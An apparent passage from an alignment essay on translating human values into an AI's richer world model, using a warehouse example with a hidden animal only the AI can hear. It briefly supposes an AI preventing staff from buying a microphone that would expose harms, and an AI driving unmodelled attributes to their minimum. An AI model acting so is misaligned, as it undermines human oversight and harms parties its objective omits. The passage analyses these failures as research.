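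*Shannon's comparison of channels characterized by optimal decision making* (Lämmel, 2019) describes an ordering, proposed by Claude Shannon in 1958, that makes more sensors comparable by also allowing changes to a sensor's input. Under it, the two toxin tests are equally good, because swapping "safe" and "toxic" at the input turns either test into the other. This makes sense for a telephone line, where the sender can choose how to encode a message. But nobody in the warehouse can swap toxic and safe stock before testing it, so Blackwell's ordering is the right one for observers. Besides leaving more sensors incomparable, Blackwell's ordering has the drawback that two noisy sensors may have no least upper bound (the counterpart of a common refinement), which matters when defining an ideal observer.

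### The same readings, different inferences

All of these comparisons assume that observers infer as much from their readings as probability theory allows, but human observers can fall far short of this with medical images. In *Prediction of cardiovascular risk factors from retinal fundus photographs via deep learning*, Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network on photographs of the back of the eye. Given one photograph of a man and one of a woman, the network could tell which was which about 97% of the time, although eye doctors had not known that such photographs revealed a patient's sex.

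Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) found something similar with X-rays in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*. Radiologists cannot see a patient's race in these images, but the models predicted self-reported race with scores of 0.91 to 0.99 on the same scale, where 0.5 is chance. The models could still do so after the researchers filtered out much of the detail. The clue may sometimes come from outside the body, since Lotter (2024), in *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays*, found that the way hospitals take and process the images also affects the predictions.

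The doctors and the models receive the same pixels, so under sensory equivalence they have the same classes. Two patients whose images have different probabilities count as different for anyone who looks at the images. To describe what doctors can tell apart in practice, we have to include limits on inference in the definition of the observer.

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) provides a way to do this. Its motivating example is an intercepted message that contains an opponent's plans in encrypted form. In Shannon's theory, the message carries a great deal of information about the plans, but it is useless to someone who can't decrypt it. The paper therefore measures information relative to a family V of predictors that the observer is able to use:

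I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

H_V(Y | X) is the average surprise, in bits, when the best predictor in V uses X to predict Y, and H_V(Y) is the average surprise when the best predictor in V predicts Y without X. If V contains every possible function, the difference H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X) is Shannon's mutual information.

An observer who can check whether the pipe's two gauges agree gets 1 bit of usable information about the pipe from their readings. Now suppose the observer can only multiply each reading by a weight and add the results, as a common statistical method called logistic regression does. The usable information is then zero, because each reading is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whether the pipe is sound or cracked, and no choice of weights lets the sum detect agreement.

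Processing a signal can never increase Shannon information about its source, but it can increase usable information. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026), which describes usable information as an "observer-relative generalization" of Shannon's, gives the example of decrypting a message. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) adds that usable information depends on direction, so a given observer may be able to predict Y well from X but X only poorly from Y. The same paper notes that an AI model's internal representation can hold a lot of information about something in a form that a simple reader of the representation cannot use. An AI could therefore represent the relevant distinction even though the people inspecting it fail to find it.

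The human's quotient therefore depends on the available tools. A doctor who can run the network on a photograph of an eye can make a new distinction without a new sensor, as could the warehouse staff if they could ask for the microphone readings. A rule that counts only what people can tell apart has to specify whether they may use a computer, and which one.

### Watching one sensor for longer

Perhaps differences between sensors matter less than this suggests, because repeated readings from one sensor can make up for the lack of another. In the linear version of the warehouse, the human worked out the amount of invisible toxin from two readings of visible spoilage. A theorem that Floris Takens proved in 1981 suggests that this is normal. It implies that almost any single noise-free sensor can reveal the complete state of a deterministic system if you take readings for long enough.

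*A probabilistic Takens theorem* (Barański, Gutman and Śpiewak, 2018) gives a modern version. Suppose that the system's next state depends smoothly enough on its current one, that different states never lead to the same next state, and that there are not too many short cycles. Take any sensor with a reasonably smooth response, and add to its reading a randomly chosen polynomial in the quantities that make up the state. If the set of possible states has dimension d, then with probability 1, any run of more than 2d successive readings identifies the state. Barański and colleagues proved that more than d readings are enough if we can ignore a set of states with probability zero.

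The reason is easiest to see with the original warehouse's eight states. A finite set of points has dimension zero, so a single reading should be enough to tell them apart. If we assign each state a random real number as its reading, the eight readings will all be different with probability 1. The staff's eyes are one of the exceptions, since they give the same reading to all four states in which the stock looks fine.

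The theorem holds for "almost any sensor", and may therefore fail for the sensor someone actually has. Barański and colleagues warn that a given sensor may fail to distinguish states, so we have to assume the experimenter can modify it. *Wasserstein Geometry of Information Loss in Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) makes the same point about sensors that read one fixed quantity. The dynamics must also be typical. *Robust methods to detect coupling among nonlinear dynamic time series* (2024) explains that the theorem can fail for a system even though it holds for others infinitesimally close to it.

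The animal in the warehouse is such a case, since in the linear model no number of readings of x₁ reveals its distress, x₃. Adding even a tiny multiple of x₃ to the sensor's reading would raise the rank of the observability matrix from 2 to 3, as we would expect from the theorem. But the human would then have a sensor that responds to the animal, which is what the human was missing. Takens's theorem therefore can't show that people don't need such a sensor, because its conclusion holds here only if they already have one.

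Someone could reply that nothing in the real world is completely isolated. An animal in a wall gives off a little heat, and perhaps a trace of this reaches the staff. This is a fair objection to the example, but then noise becomes the obstacle, as it did when the distress added slightly to the toxin. Suppose the human's reading is x₁ + 0.001x₃. The first three readings, y₀, y₁ and y₂, give the animal's distress exactly:

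x₃ = 50,000 × (y₂ − 1.7y₁ + 0.72y₀)

The factor of 50,000 also multiplies errors in the readings. If each reading is accurate to within 0.01, the estimate of x₃ can be wrong by up to 1,710 units. Later readings add very little information, because the animal's contribution to them shrinks by 30% at every step. In practice, the human still knows nothing about an animal whose distress is 1 or 2 units.

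The same problem affects nonlinear systems. *Stabilizing Embedology* (2016) explains that reconstruction from a series of readings can place very different states close together, so a small error in the readings can lead to an arbitrarily large error in the state. Casdagli, Eubank and colleagues worked out how this error grows in *State Space Reconstruction in the Presence of Noise* (1991). When a system has many dimensions and is strongly chaotic, meaning that small differences between states grow quickly, noise is amplified so much under any reconstruction method that, in their words, "determinism is lost" and the readings might as well be random.

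### Concepts that both observers must share

The theorem doesn't remove differences between observers, but a translation may not need to recover the whole state. It might be enough for certain important concepts in a human's model to have counterparts in an AI's. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives conditions that guarantee this for a single concept.

Two agents, Alice and Bob, have different models but make the same predictions about two observables, X₁ and X₂. Each agent explains the connection between the observables with a hidden variable, or latent. The latent must satisfy mediation, which means that once you know its value, X₁ gives no further information about X₂. Alice's latent is a natural latent if it also satisfies redundancy, which means that you can work out its value from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone.

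For example, suppose the warehouse serves two dining rooms from the same batch of stock, and everyone who eats toxic stock falls ill. X₁ is the health of the customers in one room, and X₂ the health of those in the other. Illness in either room reveals the toxin, so T satisfies redundancy. If X₁ and X₂ are independent once we know T, mediation holds too, and T is a natural latent for the two rooms.

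Wentworth and Lorell proved that if Alice's latent is natural, Bob's must determine it. Both observables contain the value of Alice's latent, so they share this information. Bob's latent has to account for everything they share, or else they would still be correlated once he knew its value. We can therefore work out the toxin from whatever Bob uses to explain why people in the two dining rooms fall ill together. His latent may contain much more, such as the toxin's chemical structure.

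They also proved the converse, that only natural latents have this guarantee. Bob can use X₁ itself as his latent, because once he knows X₁, it gives him no further information about X₂. We must then be able to work out Alice's latent from X₁ alone. Bob could also use X₂, so we must be able to work out her latent from X₂ alone as well, and these two requirements together are the redundancy condition.

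Real concepts rarely satisfy these conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell give a version that allows for error. If mediation fails by at most ε_med bits and each observable leaves at most ε_red bits of uncertainty about Alice's latent, then Bob's latent leaves at most ε_med + 2ε_red bits of uncertainty about Alice's.

They illustrate this with a woman named Carol, who flips a biased coin 1,000 times, notes the median (in effect, which side came up more often), then does the same with another 1,000 flips. She initially considers every bias equally likely. The two batches are independent once we know the bias, so ε_med is zero. The second batch almost always reveals the median of the first, leaving only 0.058 bits of uncertainty on average. The theorem therefore guarantees that the coin's bias determines the median to within about 0.12 bits, and a more careful calculation lowers this bound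 to 0.058. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from coins whose bias is within about 0.03 of fair, around 6% of the possibilities.

A small error in bits can be a large error in value. A translation that is wrong at random 1% of the time leaves about 0.08 bits of uncertainty about a yes/no fact, well within a bound of 0.12. That bound therefore allows an average loss of 0.1 if each mistake loses 10 units of value, and an average loss of 100 if each mistake loses 10,000.

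A natural latent also may not exist. An exact one requires a quantity that we can calculate from either of two observables and that accounts for all of the dependence between them. Temperature comes close in a gas at equilibrium, because we can estimate it from any reasonably large portion of the gas, and distant portions are nearly independent once we know it. Many things that people value may have no such pair of observables.

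The theorem also assumes that both agents make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, which is a more serious limit for comparing humans and AIs. The animal's distress could easily be a natural latent for two ultrasonic microphones in different parts of the wall. But the staff can't access the microphones and may have no predictions about them, so the theorem doesn't apply. Wentworth and Lorell explicitly allow the agents to disagree about other observables. Their guarantee covers concepts like the toxin, which show up in what both observers can see, but not concepts that depend only on the AI's extra instruments.

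### Whether learned models converge

Wentworth and Lorell point to experimental evidence that different minds often arrive at similar concepts. Some of this evidence comes from work on the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. A neural network represents each input, such as a photograph or a sentence, as a long list of numbers. According to the hypothesis, as networks improve, their representations of the world become more similar, even if some learn from images and others from text. If this were true in full detail, an observer's sensors would matter much less.

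*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) describes the evidence for convergence as "already overwhelming", and counts similarities between neural networks and the human brain as part of that evidence. But it notes that researchers don't agree on what the representations are converging towards.

Much of the dispute concerns measurement. Huh and colleagues took 1,024 pairs of images and captions from Wikipedia. For each pair, they found the ten other images that a vision model placed nearest to the image and the ten other captions that a language model placed nearest to the caption. Their score was the average share of the ten images whose own captions were among the ten captions. It measures how much the models agree about which things are similar, without requiring them to represent those things with the same numbers.

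In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that many other similarity scores go up just because models get bigger. Bigger models tend to represent each input with a longer list of numbers, which produces more accidental similarity. They also tend to have more layers, and researchers often report the best match among all pairs of layers, so two models with 40 layers each have 1,600 pairs that could match by chance. To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled which caption went with which image and counted only the similarity beyond what the shuffled data produced.

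After this correction, most of the evidence for convergence in overall structure disappeared. Agreement remained about which items are close neighbours, but not about how far apart they are. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) cautions that the local and overall measures also compare different kinds of things, so the contrast between them has no obvious interpretation.

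Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, doubted even the agreement about neighbours. With only 1,024 items, two models may share a nearest neighbour because nothing closer is available. In a larger collection, the nearest neighbour to a picture of a car might be a car in the same pose for a vision model, but the same make of car in a different pose for a language model. When the researchers increased the collection to 15 million items, agreement between vision and language models about the ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of models that both used images, or both used text, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections, so collection size alone can't explain the drop.

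When Koepke and colleagues set the number of neighbours to 1% of the collection's size, agreement stayed stable as the collection grew. They concluded that image and text models agree on broad categories but arrange the details within them differently. Longer captions increased agreement at first, but the gains stopped at 100 to 250 words. Koepke and colleagues describe the result as a set of overlapping *Umwelten*, a concept from von Uexküll that Ay and Löhr tried to make mathematical.

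Newer language models do not show a clear trend towards closer agreement either. Koepke and colleagues evaluated 55 language models and found that, among recent ones, those that did better on reasoning tests no longer agreed more closely with vision models. The trend partly continued for simpler language tests. In smaller experiments with sound, stronger language models agreed no better with an audio model than weaker ones did.

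Models can also be similar because of how engineers build them. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. On a common similarity score, models with random parameters scored 0.864, while trained models scored 0.612. The paper attributes much of the convergence to shared architecture, though Gröger and colleagues found that this score is sensitive to model size.

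None of these experiments tests the warehouse case. People took the photographs and wrote the captions, so even the models that never saw an image learned from text by people who had. Most of the experiments also leave out actions. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) calls the extension to actions "largely unexplored" and sets out to study whether models converge when they learn to predict the effects of actions. For now, the evidence supports a shared set of broad categories. A value distinction that depends on finer differences could still be lost in translation between models, and there is little reason to expect models to converge on something that only one of them can detect.

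### Gases that only one observer can separate

Differences in what observers can tell apart also have physical consequences. The physicist Edwin Jaynes gave an example in his discussion of the Gibbs paradox, a puzzle about mixing gases. A partition separates two gases at the same temperature and pressure, each filling half of a container. If the gases are different, removing the partition increases the entropy by nR log 2, where n is the total number of moles, R is the gas constant and the logarithm is natural. This increase is the same however similar the two gases are, but there is no increase if they are identical.

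In *The Gibbs Paradox*, Jaynes (1992) defined entropy for a class of molecular arrangements that agree on the quantities the experimenter has chosen to measure or control, much like a class in a predictive quotient. Two experimenters who measure different quantities can therefore assign different entropies to the same gas, and both can be right. Jaynes argued that this seems puzzling only if we think of entropy as a property of the exact arrangement of the molecules.

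To show that this has practical effects, Jaynes imagined two kinds of argon that differ only in that one dissolves in Whifnium, a fictional, undiscovered element. Until someone discovers Whifnium, chemists can assume that mixing the two kinds changes nothing and still correctly predict every measurement they can make. After the discovery, someone could make a Whifnium piston that lets the soluble kind through and blocks the other. The blocked gas does useful work by pushing the piston as it expands. A second piston, made of another fictional element that blocks only the soluble kind, gets work from that gas as well.

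The two pistons together can extract work equal to the temperature times the increase in entropy. With half a mole of each gas at 300 K, this is 8.314 × 300 × log 2 joules, or about 1.7 kJ. Either piston alone would extract half as much. An observer without the pistons can't extract any, even though the molecules might follow exactly the same paths when the gases mix freely in front of both observers.

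McGlynn (2025) calls Jaynes's treatment logically consistent but largely forgotten. *Classical Resolution of the Gibbs Paradox from the Equal Probability Principle* (2026) takes a similar approach, interpreting entropy as a measure of ignorance and connecting information to the work available from mixing gases.

Jaynes did not think the observer with the pistons had found the one true description. A third observer might discover that one of the two kinds of argon is itself a mixture, then extract still more work, and this could go on forever. If people chose not to use the new elements, their old description would still predict all their measurements.

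The argon differs from the animal in the wall in that people who know nothing about the two kinds of argon can still see a weight rise when someone uses the pistons to lift it. To them, heat from the surroundings seems to have turned entirely into work while the argon stayed the same, which would violate the second law of thermodynamics. Jaynes advises anyone who sees this to look for a quantity they have not been observing before announcing that the law is wrong.

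## Whether to keep a distinction only the AI can see

Jaynes's chemists could see a weight rise without knowing there were two kinds of argon. The warehouse staff will never see anything that depends on the trapped animal, so nothing will ever prompt them to look for it. The AI can hear the animal through its microphone. If the AI is to act on the staff's values, someone has to decide how to treat D when translating those values into its model.

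Deciding whether the translated model should keep D, the distinction between "animal calling" and "no animal calling", is separate from deciding how much value to attach to it. Suppose the translation keeps D and gives it a weight w, so that utility is −2S − 10T + wD. Setting w to 0 leads to the same choices as erasing D, so keeping D doesn't commit anyone to caring about it, and people can still change w later. Erasing D merges the two states, which fixes the value of the difference at zero and leaves no weight to change. The next section discusses how large w should be.

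Each extra yes/no fact that a model keeps doubles its number of states, so twenty of them multiply it by about a million. An AI with good sensors will detect far more than twenty facts that nobody cares about, so it needs some rule for dropping distinctions. The simplest candidate is to drop whatever people can't detect, though saving memory is the weakest argument for that rule.

### Rewards that an experiment could estimate

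*Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a much stronger argument. It studies agents that cannot see their rewards directly, and gives a simple example where the obvious approach, letting the reward depend on the hidden state of the world, fails. An agent has two actions and sees the same thing whichever it takes. The first action is always right under one hypothesis, and the second under another. The agent can never find out which hypothesis is true, however much experience it has, so it can never learn what to do.

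Kosoy compares this to valuing the condition of a Flying Spaghetti Monster when the world behaves the same whatever condition the Monster is in. She contrasts it with the case of Alice, who lives in Dominica and donates to the Against Malaria Foundation to save someone in Africa. Alice may never see the result, but the people she wants to help exist, and someone could measure how they are doing.

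Kosoy attaches rewards to what she calls instrumental states, to allow Alice's values while excluding the Monster. An instrumental state specifies the probabilities of all future observations for every way the agent could act. Hidden states that give the same probabilities share an instrumental state, so each instrumental state corresponds to one class of sensory equivalence.

Kosoy also requires the reward function to be affine and continuous. Affine means that a random mixture of states is worth the average of their values. The two-state version of the earlier five-state example imposed the same constraint. A utility function can violate it even if it gives equal value to states that the predictive quotient merges. Continuity rules out, for instance, a fixed penalty of 10 if a customer ever falls ill, however far in the future. The later the illness comes, the closer the observations are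 to those of a world where it never comes, so the penalty has to shrink towards zero.

Kosoy proved that these reward functions are exactly the ones that some experiment can estimate without bias. An experiment is a way of acting that stops with probability 1, followed by a score based on what the agent did and saw. The estimate is unbiased if the average score over many repetitions equals the reward of the starting state. For the toxin, the staff can serve the stock, wait a week, and score −10 if customers fall ill and 0 if they don't.

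A noisy experiment works too. Suppose a chemical test is positive for 90% of toxic batches and 10% of safe ones. The staff can assign −11.25 to a positive result and +1.25 to a negative one. Toxic batches then average 0.9 × (−11.25) + 0.1 × 1.25 = −10, and safe batches average 0.1 × (−11.25) + 0.9 × 1.25 = 0.

The experiment may use a lot of resources or be destructive. In another of Kosoy's examples, an agent wants to make paperclips inside a closed box. It can open a shutter to look at them, but this sets off the machinery and ruins their shape, so it has to keep the shutter closed most of the time. The reward can depend on paperclips the agent doesn't see, as long as it could look.

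The staff have no experiment for D. Their observations never depend on it, so no score based on them can average 0 when the animal is silent and −4 when it is calling. By Kosoy's test, the staff's concern for the animal is like a concern for the Monster. But the AI can easily run an experiment by listening and scoring −4 if it hears a call, so for the AI the animal is like the person in Africa.

The test gives both answers because Kosoy fixes the sets of possible actions and observations before defining anything else. This is reasonable for a theory of a single agent, but the theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer the staff's sets to the AI's. If anything, it favours the AI's, because the AI is the one that has to learn which actions are rewarding. Her argument does support dropping differences that the staff and the AI couldn't detect even by pooling their sensors and actions, unless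 the standard is an all-knowing observer, which is discussed in a later section.

Her argument is also about what an agent can learn, and an agent can act on a value it can't check. Kosoy points out that we can replace a hidden reward with its expected value, given what the agent knows, without changing the expected utility of any policy. For example, someone who thinks there is probably an animal in the wall can decide to open the wall for that reason. But the agent loses any guarantee that its choices will improve with experience.

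Kosoy's discussion of death shows why someone might accept that loss. A bodyguard robot may have to step in front of a bullet to save the person it protects. If the robot receives the same "dead" observation forever afterwards, all the states after its death form one instrumental state, which has the same reward whether the person lives or dies. Kosoy notes that allowing unobservable rewards would easily fix this but would give up learnability, and she sketches an alternative where the agent relies on an external advisor. People who buy life insurance to provide for their children also care about outcomes they will never observe, and it would be strange to call that a mistake.

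### Values in the way people divide the world

Even if the AI can learn about D, the staff may have no values about D to translate. Aronowitz, in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, argues that part of what people value lies in how they divide up the possibilities when they plan. The main example is Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish household and is now an atheist. She no longer thinks the rules about food matter, but when she plans lunch she still asks whether to have meat or dairy. If she asked instead whether to have something spicy, she might eat a different lunch. Aronowitz concludes that Masha still partly values her former way of life.

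On the opposing view, the divisions people use only serve values they hold independently of those divisions. Aronowitz accepts this for a robot whose designer wants it to escape from hedge mazes. The designer first decides what to reward, then chooses the simplified map that gives the best plans for the least computation. Human divisions also have other sources. For example, French speakers tend to use a new verb when someone changes direction, while German speakers often don't, and French speakers watching a video are more likely to say that a new event starts at the turn. Aronowitz argues that such divisions are part of what it is to value something, because they affect what people do and people's current goals don't fully explain them. Amir, Niv and Langdon (2024) also connect divisions with goals in *States as goal-directed concepts*. They observe that when we are hungry we sort objects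 by whether we can eat them, and when we are cold we sort the same objects by whether they give heat.

If divisions are part of valuing, an AI that adds D to the staff's model might be adding a new value and calling it a translation. This is a serious worry about anything that claims to act on people's behalf, but it doesn't follow from Aronowitz's account. That account is about the divisions people use when they plan, whereas the quotient is about the divisions they are able to make. In another of the examples, Hamza wants to help birds and is choosing windows for his apartment. He compares single-pane with double-pane windows, although he knows that a visible coating does much more to protect birds. His failure to think about coatings is evidence about his values because he could have thought about them. The staff have never had a chance to ignore the animal, so their silence about it is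 not evidence about their values.

Aronowitz would call Hamza ambivalent, and would let him resolve this by changing either how he divides up windows or how much he cares about birds. The staff may be similarly ambivalent. If they have always said that no animal should suffer in their building, one part of their values already covers D and another part doesn't.

Learning a new way of dividing things can also give us a good reason to change what we care about. Zaid isn't interested in birds, but he spends time with his brother, who is, and gradually picks up his brother's way of dividing things. Aronowitz thinks this gives Zaid some reason to start caring about birds. By the same reasoning, learning to think in terms of D could give the staff a reason to care about the animal, so the account doesn't support keeping D from them.

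The divisions people draw can reflect what they neglect as well as what they care about. Aronowitz discusses the philosopher Charles Mills's account of white ignorance, a pattern of inattention that keeps white people unaware of the situation of non-white people and the history behind it. A translation that treated people's existing divisions as final would preserve that inattention.

### Privacy and not wanting to know

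People would also prefer that an AI not make some distinctions. The last section described models that can predict a patient's sex from a photograph of the eye and race from an X-ray. The AI in the warehouse might infer from camera footage of an employee walking that she is pregnant. She has a strong claim that the system should not record this.

However, she can find out that she is pregnant without the AI, so a rule that erased only what people can't detect would keep the fact she wants deleted. She objects to her employer having the information. Privacy is a reason to delete a particular fact when the person it concerns has a claim to secrecy, whether or not anyone else could have noticed it. The animal has no such claim, since ignoring its distress doesn't protect it.

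Deletion can also be hard, since filtering the X-rays did not stop the models from predicting race. To check that a medical system isn't relying on race, someone has to compare its results for patients of different races, which requires keeping a record of race somewhere.

Not wanting to know something is different from wanting it kept secret. Many people who have a parent with Huntington's disease decline the genetic test that would show whether they will develop it. They care a great deal whether they have the gene, but prefer not to be told. An AI could respect this preference by taking the fact into account without reporting it to them.

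Sometimes this is impossible because the action reveals the fact. If a doctor offers a certain drug only to carriers of a gene, every patient offered it learns that they carry the gene. A patient might reasonably ask the doctor to ignore the gene, and the request should usually be decisive, since any harm from ignoring it would fall mostly on the patient. The staff could make a similar request about the animal, perhaps because they would find the information upsetting. But the harm from granting that request would fall on the animal, so the staff's discomfort is only one thing to weigh against the animal's distress.

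### The price of ignoring the animal

We can calculate that loss if we take the original utility function as given. Suppose an animal is calling with probability 0.2, which lowers utility by 4, and opening the wall lowers it by 1. An AI that keeps D opens the wall only when it hears an animal, so it gains 4 − 1 = 3 with probability 0.2, or 0.6 on average. An AI that has erased D never opens the wall and gains nothing, so erasing D loses an average of 0.6 per decision.

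An observer who cared about the animal but couldn't hear it would do no better at these odds, because always opening the wall gains 0.2 × 4 − 1 = −0.2. This changes when animals are more common:

| Probability of an animal | Average gain if the AI values D and can hear the animal | Average gain if the AI values D but can't hear it | Average gain if the AI has erased D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0 (never opens the wall) | 0 |
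| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 (always opens the wall) | 0 |

At a probability of 0.5, the loss per decision is 0.5 from lacking a microphone and 1.5 from erasing D. Being unable to detect something is therefore quite different from giving it no value, but the human's quotient does not distinguish the two.

Someone who is unsure whether the animal's distress matters can still use the calculation. If they give a 50% chance that it matters as much as the utility function says, the expected benefit of a rescue falls from 4 to 2, and ignoring D lowers expected utility by 0.2 × (2 − 1) = 0.2 per decision. Below 25%, a rescue is not worthwhile, and erasing D loses nothing.

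### Do people value what they will never experience?

Someone might put that chance at zero because they believe nothing matters to people except their own experiences. If they were right, the human's quotient would keep every value distinction.

The best-known argument against this belief is the thought experiment in *The Experience Machine* (Nozick, 1974). Scientists can stimulate your brain so that you seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend, while your body floats in a tank. You choose the experiences in advance, but once inside you think they are really happening. Nozick asked whether you would plug in for life, and expected most people to refuse. If they would refuse, they want to do things and be a certain kind of person, not just have the experience of it.

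In the 1974 version, you leave the tank briefly every two years to choose your next experiences, so the machine and ordinary life would fall into different classes for anyone who could wait two years. In 1989, Nozick removed the breaks and described a case closer to the animal in the wall. We would not want our children to have happy lives that depended on "deceptions they would never detect", with friends who secretly mock their work and a partner who is secretly unfaithful. If the children had no way of finding out, their lives would fall into the same class as lives with genuine friendship and love, but Nozick thought we would still consider the deceived lives worse.

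Philosophers long treated this as a decisive argument, but experiments have weakened it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* reports that Dan Weijers found 84% of participants refused the 1974 machine, but 34% of those who refused gave reasons that ignored the terms of the story, such as a worry that the machine would break down. When he asked about a stranger who had already spent half of her life in a machine, 55% chose the machine for her. *The experience machine and the expertise defense* (Löhr, 2018) found that philosophers were also susceptible to these problems.

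The most influential criticism is that people prefer whatever life they already have. Felipe De Brigard asked 72 American students to imagine learning that their lives so far had taken place inside a machine. Only 13% of those told that they were really prisoners wanted to leave. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, argues that such results support an explanation based on cognitive biases, including this preference for the status quo. But 54% of the students told nothing about their real lives wanted to leave. A preference for the status quo can't explain why they would give up the only life they knew. Some may have been curious or hoped for something better, but the result hardly suggests that reality doesn't matter to people.

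The preference for a familiar life may not be a bias. *Experience machine experiments* describes Basil Smith's suggestion that people want to keep their existing relationships, which could be a rational reason to stay where they are.

Other philosophers have avoided the problem by comparing two lives that feel exactly the same, one real and one in a machine. This test suits our purposes better because the lives differ only in ways the person can't notice, whereas the original machine also offers more pleasure. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions About the Experience Machine*, tried a version in which people advised a stranger, and over 90% chose the real life. However, participants had no option to say that the lives were equally good, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. Choosing the real life also means giving up no pleasure, so even someone who was almost certain that only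 pleasure matters might choose it. The result is evidence that people give reality some weight, but not that they give it much.

The case for keeping D doesn't depend on how this debate ends, because the debate is about what makes a life good for the person living it. A hedonist, who thinks that only pleasure and pain matter, can reject Nozick's argument and still care about the animal, because the animal's distress is an experience even though no human shares it. To justify erasing D, one would need the much narrower view that nothing matters except the experiences of the people whose values we are translating. On that view, Alice's donation would matter only for the satisfaction it gives her.

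A few participants refused the machine because they had responsibilities to others or because a girlfriend would be sad. These answers, which researchers set aside, went against Nozick's instruction to ignore such concerns. But they are direct evidence that people care how others fare even when they themselves would never find out.

### Harms that came before the instruments

People have often been harmed by things they could not see. Microbes killed patients long before anyone knew that they caused disease. In the 1910s and 1920s, factory workers who painted watch dials with radium swallowed some of it from their brushes, and many fell ill years later. People agree that these harms mattered even before instruments could detect their causes.

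These examples give less support for keeping D than they seem to. Microbes and radium both made people visibly ill, so they resemble the toxin. An observer who could try every action and wait long enough would have distinguished infected patients from uninfected ones without a microscope, and in the 1840s the physician Ignaz Semmelweis did reduce deaths in a Vienna maternity ward by making doctors wash their hands. The examples are a good reason not to use an observer with a short time horizon or limited powers of inference, but the human's quotient, as defined here, would have kept these distinctions anyway.

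The idea that a harm exists before any instrument detects it also applies to the animal. Suppose the AI counts exactly the distinctions the staff can currently make. Today, freeing the animal scores −1. If the staff buy an ultrasonic microphone tomorrow, the same rescue will score 3, although nothing has changed for the animal. If there were an animal the AI couldn't free, the microphone would lower the AI's score from 0 to −4, so the AI would have a reason to prevent the purchase. Fixing the list of distinctions on a particular date would remove this incentive, but then the AI would ignore everything people learned afterwards.

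Keeping the option to restore D is also useful because people may get better instruments or change their minds about what matters. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the staff will come to care about the animal to the degree specified in the utility function, and that the AI will then make 1,000 more decisions like the one above. By the values the staff would then have, the ability to restore D is worth 0.1 × 1,000 × 0.6 = 60 on average, so it makes sense to give up as much as 60 to keep it.

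This argument only counts against erasure that is hard to undo. An AI that still has its original model and its microphone can restore D whenever someone asks. An AI may be unable to do so if its developers trained it entirely on the merged states or if its old recordings are gone. The argument also doesn't justify keeping every distinction. Keeping the exact temperature of each shelf, for example, is worth very little if the chance that it will turn out to matter is one in a million.

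### What happens to attributes left out of an objective

An AI that erases D fails to help the animal, and it could also make things worse, because an AI trying hard to improve some things may use up others to do it. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this with a world that has L attributes, where people want more of each. A robot pursues an objective that includes only some of them. The attributes compete for limited resources, so once those resources are fully in use, increasing one attribute requires reducing another.

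Their first result is that if the robot settles on a final state, every attribute missing from its objective ends up at its minimum. If one were higher, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the objective includes.

They illustrate the problem with a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The best outcome is 5 of each, for a total of 20. A system that maximizes only revenue and engagement quality gets about 7.1 of each and leaves the other two at zero, for a total of about 14.1.

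The loss in that example is limited, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also proved that utility can fall below any given level when two conditions hold. First, for every level of utility, the set of possible states at least that good must be compact, which roughly means that a large enough change in any direction makes the world either impossible or worse than that level. This happens, for example, when each attribute becomes less valuable, or harder to increase, the more of it there is. Second, some missing attribute must be able to fall far enough. If the first condition fails, the robot could pursue at least one incomplete objective forever without utility staying below some fixed level.

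Suppose a fan keeps the warehouse stock fresh, but its ultrasonic noise distresses the animal. Running the fan at speed n makes the stock √n better and the animal n worse off. The best speed is 0.25, which makes the stock 0.5 better and the animal 0.25 worse off. If the AI has erased the animal's distress from its world model, it will keep increasing the speed. At a speed of 100, the stock is 10 better and the animal 100 worse off, a net loss of 90.

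The second condition makes a large difference. If the animal's distress can never exceed 4, as in the original warehouse, the net effect at a speed of 100 is 10 − 4, a gain of 6. This is still a bad outcome for the animal, but not a disaster by the original utility function. If the fan is silent, the AI has no reason to harm the animal. The theorem therefore applies to missing attributes that compete with the AI's goals and can get much worse, and we can't assume that every erased distinction is of this kind. The NeurIPS 2020 meta-review of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* was positive overall but included a concern about how well the results apply to current real-world settings.

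One of the two remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest is for people to inspect the world regularly and rewrite the objective to mention the attributes they currently care about most, relative to the resources each one takes. If the robot wastes nothing and doesn't change the world too quickly between inspections, each step is an improvement. But this assumes that people can see the whole state. The staff would never add the animal to the objective, because nothing would look wrong to them.

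The other remedy is to forbid the AI from changing any attribute that its objective leaves out. This could work even if nobody has decided what the animal's distress is worth, but only if the AI's model keeps D. An AI that has merged the states with and without distress cannot check whether it has moved from one to the other. If its model keeps D but its objective gives D a weight of zero, the AI could still follow an instruction to leave D unchanged. It would then turn down the fan, but the same instruction would forbid it to free the animal.

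## Putting a value on a distinction people have never seen

If the translated model keeps D, it needs separate utilities for the states with and without a calling animal. The staff have never given any, because they can only value the classes in their own quotient. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, from the 1960s, connects the two. In this theory, the value of a coarse event is the average of the values of its parts, weighted by how likely each part is if the event happens:

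V(class) = P(D = 0 | class) × V(class, D = 0) + P(D = 1 | class) × V(class, D = 1)

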